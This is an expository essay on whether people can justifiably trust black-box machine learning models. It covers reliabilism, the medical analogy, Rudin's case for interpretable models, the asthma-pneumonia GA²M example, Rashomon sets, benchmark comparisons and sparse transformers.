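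Breiman objected that a data modeller's conclusions describe the model's mechanism, which may be a poor imitation of nature's. The usual checks often miss this. In a simulation with seven input variables, Breiman controlled how nonlinear the true relationship was, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Different models of the same data can also pass the same checks and lead to different conclusions about the mechanism. A model that people can read may therefore give them a false account of the process that produced the data.

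Breiman had formed these opinions as a consultant. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which of the thousands of compounds it sampled each year contained chlorine. Measuring a compound's mass spectrum was fast and cheap, but working out its structure from the spectrum took painstaking work by a trained chemist. Breiman used 25,000 known compounds to train a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes–no questions, and another 5,000 to test it. The tree was right for 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. In another project, Breiman tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables, with five years of data for training and two for testing. The model gave too many false alarms, and the project failed. In both projects, the results on held-out data showed whether the model worked.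 The chlorine model wasn't much of a black box, though, because its questions drew on what chemists knew about the marks chlorine leaves in a spectrum.

Judea Pearl, known for his work on causation, recalls in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that he was unhappy with Breiman's emphasis on prediction when the paper appeared. The ozone project shows why prediction may not be enough. Weekday traffic in Los Angeles hardly varied, so the data contained little information about how driving less would affect ozone. A model could have forecast the next day's ozone level perfectly without helping an official decide whether to restrict cars.

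### The argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that critics of black-box models object to a practice already common in medicine, relying on something that works without knowing how. People expect experts to explain their decisions as a structural engineer explains a bridge, by citing loads, materials and margins of error. Engineers can do this because they know most of the causes that matter. Doctors often don't know them, and justify treatments by trials and experience instead. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

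Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed this was false. Researchers expected high doses of vitamins to protect against cancer, but in one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never gain approval, although most start from a plausible account of how they should work. London concludes that careful testing deserves more weight than explanation where causal knowledge is this patchy. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no evidence that some benefit makes up for any lost accuracy.

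London asks for much more than a good score on a held-out test. He wants regulators to approve a model for particular uses, as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and developers to test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics. Before doctors rely on the model, he wants a trial that compares it with current practice and measures results that matter to patients. The analogy with drugs depends on this trial, because a drug trial measures whether patients do better with the drug, whereas a held-out test measures only how often a model's outputs agree with labels. The history of aspirin therefore does not support trusting a model that has passed only a held-out test.

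*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a paper in which Maya Krishnan goes further and questions whether there is a black-box problem at all. Krishnan argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who call for interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. They tend to want it for the sake of something else, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, and they can often pursue that aim directly. For example, a bank can check whether its lending model treats two groups differently by comparing the decisions for both.

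The argument works well for aims that people can state and measure in advance, but less well for diagnosis, where the fault is often one that nobody thought to measure. Still, repairing a model doesn't always require interpreting it, as the case of OpenAI's goblins showed.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism, a philosophical theory that Alvin Goldman introduced in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. By this standard, people are justified in trusting their eyesight in good light even if they don't know how vision works. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the idea to algorithms, calls it computational reliabilism, and contrasts it with the demand for transparency.

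Under the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and the person has reasons to believe that account. Computational reliabilism holds instead that the person is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. "True" here means adequate for the purpose at hand.

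Since nobody can observe reliability directly, S needs evidence of it, which Durán calls reliability indicators. These are methods, measurements, skills and practices that give people grounds to regard an algorithm as reliable. People trust a microscope, for example, because its makers applied the laws of optics, because its users know what they are looking at, and because other scientists can accept or reject what they report. Durán groups the indicators for algorithms under three headings:

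- **Technical performance** includes accuracy, tests on unfamiliar data, the handling of errors, and the past successes and failures of the methods used.
- **Scientific practice** includes the expertise of the people involved and the established theories and concepts built into the algorithm.
- **Social construction of reliability** includes debate, replication and further experiments through which a community accepts or rejects the outputs.

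The indicators justify treating the algorithm as reliable, and its reliability justifies believing a particular output. Neither step requires knowing which features the algorithm used.

AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a good example. Every two years, biologists hold a competition to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can train a model on the answers. AlphaFold won in 2018, and its second version did so well in 2020 that observers spoke of a revolution in biology. Beisbart reports that AlphaFold 2 has since predicted more than 200 million structures, and that comparisons with measurements indicate that a large share are highly accurate. Durán points out that biologists and chemists were closely involved in developing the system, even though they had little idea how programmers implemented its key parts. Other researchers keep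 checking its predictions against their own data. Given this record, Beisbart thinks people are justified in believing that the next prediction will be true, or at least an excellent approximation.

The social indicators can also narrow a claim of reliability. In 2020, a BenevolentAI system identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. According to Durán, the system's users accepted this limit, and later laboratory work supported the drug's use for other patients.

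The theory requires more than accuracy. Durán discusses a network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an AUC of 0.95. Its developers had ruled out some technical faults, but the network had no connection with any established knowledge about crime, so Durán finds no justification for believing its outputs. He adds that transparency wouldn't supply one, because learning that the network measured the curvature of the mouth would explain how it reached the label "criminal" without giving anybody a reason to accept it.

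That is true, but the same discovery would give everybody a strong reason to reject the label. Knowing the features can therefore undermine trust even when it isn't needed to establish it, and someone who doesn't know them has one less way to find out that a model is unsound. The theory also lacks a rule for combining indicators. Durán acknowledges that they may conflict and that their weight depends on the context, so two careful reviewers could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a model is reliable.

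### Why organisations accept tested models

Once somebody has labelled the test data, scoring another model takes little work, and the result is a number that managers, customers and competitors can compare. Explaining a network's learned features takes specialists much longer, and a buyer could not use the explanation to work out which of two networks makes fewer mistakes. Using a model often saves work as well. The Environmental Protection Agency had too few chemists for the number of spectra it had, and many organisations turn to a model for similar reasons.

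An organisation can also limit the harm from undetected faults by releasing a model in stages, first to a few users and then to more. How much protection this gives depends on how rare the faults are. If a serious error occurs with probability p in each case, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For large n, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n cases falls to 5% when the error rate p is about 3/n. A first stage of 3,000 cases without a serious error is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the model then handles a million cases a year, it could still make up to about a thousand serious errors annually. Staged release works well against common faults, as long as somebody notices them, but offers little protection against rare ones.

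Defenders also point out that human experts can't fully explain their own judgments. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly believe that a bird they see is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert recognises the bird from long experience. Only the expert's belief is justified, although the expert couldn't describe the mental process behind it. Smart and colleagues think that people who act on the outputs of black-box models have already adopted reliabilism, mostly without realising it.

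London makes a similar point about doctors. Their patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, so doctors adjust for age, sex and other illnesses using judgment they can't explain, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust differently. Anyone with access to a model can at least measure its errors by running it on thousands of past cases, a test few doctors would agree to take.

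### Reliable for which cases?

A process that is reliable in one environment can fail in another. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light more strongly, and Smart and colleagues mention that dragonflies often land in pools of it and get stuck. A model can fail in the same way under distribution shift, when the data it receives in use differ from the data used to test it. The theory behind Breiman's algorithmic culture assumes that all the data are drawn independently from the same distribution, and a held-out test can't check this assumption for future cases.

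Even a simple shift in the data can greatly change how far an output can be trusted. Suppose the chlorine model remains 95% accurate both on compounds that contain chlorine and on those that don't, and the agency runs it on 10,000 new ones. If half contain chlorine, the model correctly flags 4,750 and wrongly flags 250, so a flag is right 95% of the time. If only 500 contain chlorine, it correctly flags 475 and wrongly flags 475 of the other 9,500, so a flag is right half the time. The model and its error rates are the same in both cases.

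Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though reports suggest that the company exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Grote says in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters in medicine for two reasons, the threat to generalisation and the risk that doctors and models will make worse decisions together.

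Defenders reply by attaching conditions to trust. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of a face-recognition system that works well until people start wearing surgical masks. Its users should suspend their trust while the masks are on, and may resume it when the old conditions return or when developers have adapted the system and shown that it works with masks. This advice is sensible when the change is as visible as a mask, but it is harder to follow when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and the new images differ in a way that only the network detects. A developer who knew that the model relied on brightness would know to check the new machine. Without that knowledge, the hospital has to monitor the model's results and hope to notice a decline early.

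### Drugs stay the same and models change

A trial of aspirin remains relevant because every tablet contains the same active molecule, but developers often retrain their models. Under the CACE principle ("changing anything changes everything"), a change to one part of a model can alter its behavior elsewhere, so tests of last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's.

An organisation can respond by freezing a version and treating its successor as a new product that needs its own approval. London also calls for continuing audits as clinical circumstances change. These matter for frozen versions too, because a hospital's patients, equipment and habits change. Repeating a held-out test for a new version may take an afternoon, but repeating a trial that follows patients can take years, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model again. Organisations may be tempted to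 rerun only the test each time and assume that the trial's result still holds.

### Which output is wrong?

A model's track record shows how often it is wrong, but not which outputs are wrong. If a model is right in 95% of cases, one output in twenty is wrong and may look exactly like the rest. Some models also give confidence scores. AlphaFold gives one for each part of a predicted structure, so a biologist can treat the doubtful parts with caution. But a confidence score is also judged by its track record. If nine in ten outputs with a certain score are correct, the user still doesn't know which one is wrong. On unfamiliar inputs the score may be uninformative, as the digit classifier's was for random noise.

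The problem largely disappears when people can check an output by other means. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that opacity does not matter for knowledge in such cases. For example, a laboratory can check a predicted protein structure by measuring it before spending years working on the protein, but a doctor who has to act on a predicted risk of death cannot check the prediction first.

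In a 2020 talk, Paul Humphreys used this point to object to reliabilism as a whole. He argued that an error can be too rare to affect a model's success rate but bad enough that people should stop regarding the model as reliable. Durán illustrates this with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included a module that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently and produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it.

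In answer, Durán first separates random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error recurs when people rerun the algorithm under similar conditions, it is very unlikely to be bad luck. This test doesn't help much with trained models, because a classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, so nearly every error it has learned will count as systematic.

For systematic errors, Durán proposes looking for the reliability indicator that failed. The indicator may have been inadequate for new conditions, as with the masks, or incorrect, as when the developers of the face classifier took accuracy as proof of scientific value. It may also have been missing, as with NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name, a possibility that nobody assessing the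 system had considered. This explanation concerns the data and the people who checked them, and it suggests a repair without requiring anyone to know how the algorithm worked internally.

This method of diagnosis is useful when there is evidence of the fault outside the model, but someone has to notice the error and recognise what is odd about the case. Durán suggests that doctors should have compared the score with the woman's medical history, but concedes that checking every output would defeat the purpose of the system. He would reserve such checks for critical outputs, such as a flag for drug misuse. That would protect people the system wrongly flags, but it would not find those it wrongly clears.

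### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Arguments for trusting black-box models often compare them with things people already trust. Duede believes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning but argues that none of the familiar comparisons explains why. Deep learning's overall track record is weak evidence about any particular model, and nobody has counted the failed attempts. A model's own test results are better evidence, but training can produce many models that score equally well and behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification. In some fields, extreme cases are also so varied that no test set contains a fair sample of them.

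People have further reasons to trust scientific instruments. A Geiger counter works because radiation passing through the gas in its tube sets off a cascade of electrons, whether or not the user understands it. Galileo improved his telescopes even though the optics of the time couldn't explain them. Duede calls such instruments physically mediated, and calls others, such as computer simulations, theoretically mediated. People trust the procedure a simulation carries out because they know the principles behind it and when those principles hold. A trained network belongs in neither group. Its output is a mathematical function of its input, no physical process connects that output to the patient or the protein, and nobody knows what principles, if any, the function embodies.

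Duede's distinction also exposes a weakness in the comparison with drugs. Aspirin resembles the Geiger counter because it works through a chemical process that will also operate in the next patient. A network's features, however, may predict the right answer only because of a regularity in the training data, which can disappear when the data change.

Duede also doesn't think that a model resembles a human expert. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because the mathematician has a proof that other mathematicians can examine. Such trust ultimately depends on somebody who can evaluate the reasons. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could at present examine them. Some methods estimate how an output would change if the input were slightly different, but they don't reveal reasons, and researchers lack principles for deciding when those methods are dependable.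 Even the bird-watcher, an apparent counterexample, can usually be asked about the beak or the song after saying "flycatcher", and another expert can look at the same bird.

These arguments are stronger against relying on a track record alone than against Durán's theory, which requires several kinds of evidence and doesn't classify models as instruments or experts. Duede himself expects experiments on the models to provide a new kind of justification, but admits that the techniques are still immature. Until they improve, trust in a model like AlphaFold rests on blind tests, biological knowledge and constant checking that few commercial models can match.

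### Human procedures around the output

Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism as an account of knowledge but deny that it can justify decisions about bail, loans or prison terms, which need more than an output that is probably true. People affected by such decisions should be able to contest them, and somebody should have to answer for them. A prisoner can't argue with a risk score or tell the model about circumstances for which it has no input. Smart and colleagues therefore want organisations to surround the model with a "wrapper" of human procedures for challenge and review, and to check regularly that the model still fits the population it serves.

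A judge who reviews a model's score can correct errors that the model can't, because the judge can hear evidence that was never in the data. But a judge who doesn't know which facts the score already reflects may count a previous conviction twice, once through the score and once directly, or may dismiss a new fact, wrongly assuming that the score includes it. To avoid these mistakes, the judge needs to know at least which inputs the model receives and roughly how they affect the result.

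## The case for using models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, which are simple enough that a person can read how they reach each prediction. A judge who can read a risk model can see which facts it counts and which it leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, doesn't consider how serious the current charge is. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin thinks many of them may not know this.

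### Explanations that are not the model

The usual alternative is to keep the black-box model and add a post hoc explanation, which is produced afterwards by a separate method, often a simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because if the simpler model always matched the black box, people could use it instead. Users can't tell whether their own case is one that the explanation gets wrong.

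An explanation model may match a black box's outputs but reach them in a different way. Age and criminal record correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so an explanation model that uses race could closely imitate a black box that uses only age and criminal record. The resulting explanation would be that the black box predicted a defendant's arrest because the defendant is black, which would be false. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Other explanations leave out too much to be useful. In one of Rudin's examples, the saliency map for a photograph of a dog looks essentially the same whether it shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" or for "transverse flute".

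The argument proves that g is imperfect, but Rudin goes further and concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the explanations or the black box. That doesn't follow for every purpose. A developer looking for faults can use a rough explanation to guess what is wrong, then test the guess on the model itself. The argument is stronger for a defendant, who has only one case and gains little from an explanation that is right about most other people's.

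For predicting arrests, Rudin offers a model that consists of three rules. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, for example, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces error by at least one percentage point. The resulting model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the county's data, its rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Having fewer inputs also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared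 with 3% for a form with three.

COMPAS is a rather weak benchmark, however. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says people could probably read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a trained network.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid deploying a black-box model where an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would force them to try some. Rudin expects resistance, because a company can charge for each prediction of a secret model but not for those of a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Interpretable models also take more expertise and computing time to build.

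### An additive model, term by term

Three rules are too crude for many medical predictions. A generalised additive model, or GAM, allows more detail by giving each input its own curve and adding up the results. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use a version that also has terms for pairs of inputs, known as a GA²M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

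Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as a patient's probability p of dying, and β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everybody. Each fⱼ is a function of one input, such as age, that a person can view as a graph. Each fᵢⱼ is a function of two inputs together, shown as a heat map. For yes–no outcomes, the function g is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the right-hand side adds up to s, the probability p is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the same function the digit classifier uses for its activations.

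The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a widely used model of this kind. Its curves come from boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree can use only one input or one pair of inputs, so the trees for each input add up to a single curve. Caruana and colleagues fit the single-input curves first, then look for pairs that account for the remaining errors. Their model of pneumonia deaths has 56 terms, one for each of its 46 inputs and one for each of 10 pairs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. They shift each term to average zero over the training patients, so that deleting a term doesn't push the predictions up or down overall.

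Consider a patient aged 86 with a temperature above 41.5°C. The baseline is about −2.197, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Age adds 0.35, and the fever adds about 1. Suppose that the pair term for age and breathing rate adds another 0.10 and that all other terms are zero.

| Term | Contribution | Running total | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 14% |
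| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.847 | 30% |
| Age with breathing rate | +0.10 | −0.747 | 32% |

These sums are the model's actual calculation, so Rudin's objection to separate explanations doesn't apply to them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia model grew out of a project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model that uses straight lines instead of curves. But another method in the project learned rules that people could read, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

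Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death described a real pattern in the data. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the care that kept them alive.

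The researchers concluded that the neural networks, trained on the same data, must have learned the pattern too. Caruana and colleagues call this certain, but they don't report confirming it by inspecting the networks. The researchers knew several possible repairs, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received intensive treatment and so been rated low-risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern as a single negative weight that anybody could change.

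Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their GA²M on one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, and the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Suppose the term contributed −0.3 for the patient in the table. It would lower the patient's predicted risk from 32% to 26%, and deleting it would reverse that. An expert could also redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Neither change alters any other term, whereas a neural network retrained without the asthma input could still learn part of the same pattern from related inputs, such as chronic lung disease.

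The new model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. The rule-learning method had missed both patterns. In the summary of a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers say they believe the 1990s network had learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease, though nobody knew it then. If they are right, the network would still have endangered other patients after the asthma fault was fixed.

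Diagnosing the fault took more than reading the terms, because somebody had to know enough medicine to find the asthma term absurd. Doctors might have missed a harmful term if they had no expectations about it. Deleting the asthma term also didn't reveal the true risk for asthmatics without intensive care, because the data contained hardly any such patients. Whether the term was a fault depended on how the model was used. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under the care they actually receive.

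Larger models are harder to read. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues used 3,956 inputs, and their model had more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, or by their effect on one patient, for whom fewer than 100 typically matter. A term that endangers a small group could still rank low on the overall list. Individual terms can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the heat maps in EBMs are often so irregular that users can't check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each pair of inputs to a smooth hill-shaped function. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as ordinary GAMs and approached the accuracy of GA²Ms, so the extra readability seems to have slightly reduced accuracy.

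### Many good models

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice, but London and Rudin disagree less than their language suggests. London objects to giving up accuracy without a compensating benefit, and Rudin's proposed rule applies only where a simpler model is just as accurate. They differ mainly over how often such a model exists.

Rudin's main theoretical reason for optimism is what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes it as the existence of many models that predict equally well but process the data in substantially different ways. For a class of models F, an error measure L and a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to that of the best model f*:

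R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

The set can be large because there are so many possible models. With 30 inputs, for example, there are 142,506 ways to pick five, and if the inputs are correlated, many of these choices will contain nearly the same information. Noise enlarges the set further, because a complex model's finer distinctions add little accuracy when chance decides much of the outcome. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), co-written by Rudin, reports proofs, for specific cases, that noisy data tend to produce large Rashomon sets. It adds that simple, accurate models tend to exist when the set is large. If a set contains thousands of models, a developer has a fair chance of finding a readable one.

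This argument is about likelihood, and it is stronger for noisy outcomes such as arrests or loan defaults than for recognising a dog in a clear photograph. The effect also limits what people can learn from a readable model. Reading two models in the set may give different accounts of which inputs matter, and each account can be accurate for its own model. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that the average AUC of four additive methods on ten datasets differed by less than 0.2%, so even a developer committed to GAMs has to choose between them on other grounds.

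### Does readability cost accuracy?

On the pneumonia data, the GA²M had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 and 0.846 for two black-box methods built from many decision trees. For hospital readmission, it practically tied with the better of the two, 0.783 against 0.784. Both results are for tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a meaningful quantity, such as age. Rudin claims that differences in performance between methods on such data are often insignificant, and that reading a model can raise accuracy by helping people find mistakes in the data. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting the data after reading the results improved it much more. An odd-looking curve for heart rate in the pneumonia model revealed a quirk of this kind. The dataset recorded no rates between 40 and 120,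 apparently because someone had entered them all as zero, for "normal".

In most recent comparisons, interpretable models performed only slightly worse than black-box models on tabular data. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested their own additive model on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification. They also summarise a study by Kruschel and colleagues, in which seven additive models were competitive with five black-box models on 20 datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which black-box models outperformed interpretable ones by a limited margin.

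An older style of evidence, however, slightly favours neural networks over generalised additive models (GAMs). *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, found that published studies reported neural networks as better on 27% of datasets, GAMs on 19%, and neither on 9%. Most of these networks were small, and 70% of those with a reported depth had a single hidden layer.

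Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested their model under distribution shift, by cutting a region out of the training data and testing on cases from inside it. On 18 of 22 datasets, R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for) fell less for their additive model than for LightGBM, a popular method that adds up decision trees. The average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets contributed more than half of that, and the median was about 0.12. This may be because smooth curves predict better than steps where there are no data. However, the additive model includes every possible pair of inputs, which for the pneumonia data would mean 1,035 heat maps. Its results are therefore little evidence of how accurate a model would be if a doctor could read it in full.

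The choice of interpretable method matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but included no black-box models. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, predicted quantities best. No method was consistently best at classification, so a developer has to try several. Methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train.

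Meanwhile, black-box models have improved. In 2025, neural networks and boosted trees held the top places on *TabArena* (2025), a public ranking of models for tabular data. Foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables, lead a version of the ranking in *TabAbax* (2026) that covers 99 methods and 51 datasets. The top model, Kumo-Tabular, wins about 95% of its comparisons with other methods. TabArena rates models by Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). Elo counts wins but not their size, so a model can lead by a wide margin while making only slightly fewer errors. Still, Rudin's rule would now require comparing a readable model with these networks, not just with boosted trees.

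### Images and language

GA²Ms fail when the outcome depends on three or more inputs jointly. Suppose there are three switches, each on or off at random, and a lamp lights when an odd number of them are on. If you know the positions of only two switches, the chance that the lamp is lit is still 50%. Single-input and pair terms therefore contribute nothing, and the best GA²M always predicts 50%, even though the rule is simple. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise reports that GAMs perform worse on data where such high-order interactions dominate. Photographs and sentences are examples. A dark pixel means nothing by itself because its contribution depends on hundreds of others.

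Rudin argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. One example is case-based reasoning, where a model classifies a picture by its similarity to known examples. A person can look at the examples, but the network still measures similarity using its learned features. It may match two pictures of birds because of their brightness or texture, while the person assumes the match is based on the shape of the beak.

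Another design makes a network score a list of concepts that people have named in advance, such as "wing colour", and compute its answer from those scores alone. People can then read and correct the scores. But someone has to choose and label the concepts, and the network can't use a useful pattern that nobody has named, like the signs of sex in a photograph of the retina. For a language model, the list would never be complete. The designer must either accept worse predictions or add a channel for all other information, which would be as hard to read as before.

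OpenAI researchers have tried to make a language model readable without choosing its concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily mix many features. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average activation.

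The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One channel detects an opening mark and another records its type. The network later finds the mark's position and copies the mark's type to the end.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list within a list, which needs two. Gao and colleagues saw that a very long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then use too few brackets. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Developers hope readable models will let them identify failures this way, before anyone has observed them.

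Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way. They had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. They explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In the circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can each be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This makes the small models more readable but does not reduce the computing power they need.

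### Do readers catch the mistakes?

All of this assumes that people use a readable model well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with help from a linear model. Some saw its weights, and the others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always predicted the same rounded price. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from the way the model was presented.

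The two-input model is short enough to state in full:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model overvalues apartments with too many bathrooms. It predicts $1,190,000 for a 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that sold for $649,000. The researchers also invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model predicts $1,516,000.

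In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights of either model stayed closer to its inflated price than those who didn't (p = 0.003). The published variance figures imply an average difference of about $37,000. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave a stronger result, with a difference of about $7,000 on a prediction of roughly $152,000. Neither experiment found a significant difference of this kind for the two-bathroom apartment.

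The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of weights had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that certain apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model, but there was no significant difference among people who were warned.

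The findings are good evidence that showing people a model's workings can distract them, and that designers can prevent this fairly easily. An interface could ask for the user's own estimate first, flag unusual cases, or hide the weights until someone asks for them. It is less clear how far the results extend, because the participants were members of the public recruited online and worked with only one linear model. Doctors or judges, with more knowledge and more at stake, might behave differently. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, discusses the result alongside others in which explanations helped people notice that a model relied on biased inputs, with detection rates of around half or somewhat more.

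The experiments also tested a different task from the one that exposed the asthma term. Participants judged apartments one at a time, with a prediction in front of them. The pneumonia researchers examined the whole model before any patient depended on it, and had time to ask whether each term made sense. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also examined their model when they designed their study. They used its weight for bathrooms to find apartments it would get wrong, and they remark that this would have been harder with a black box.

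## The case for recovering the features from inside the network

The pneumonia researchers could delete the asthma term because their model was a list of separate terms. A neural network has no such list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover something like it after training by finding the features a network has learned and working out how they combine to produce an output. If they succeed, developers could keep their most accurate models and still find out why one failed.

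### Same output, different causes

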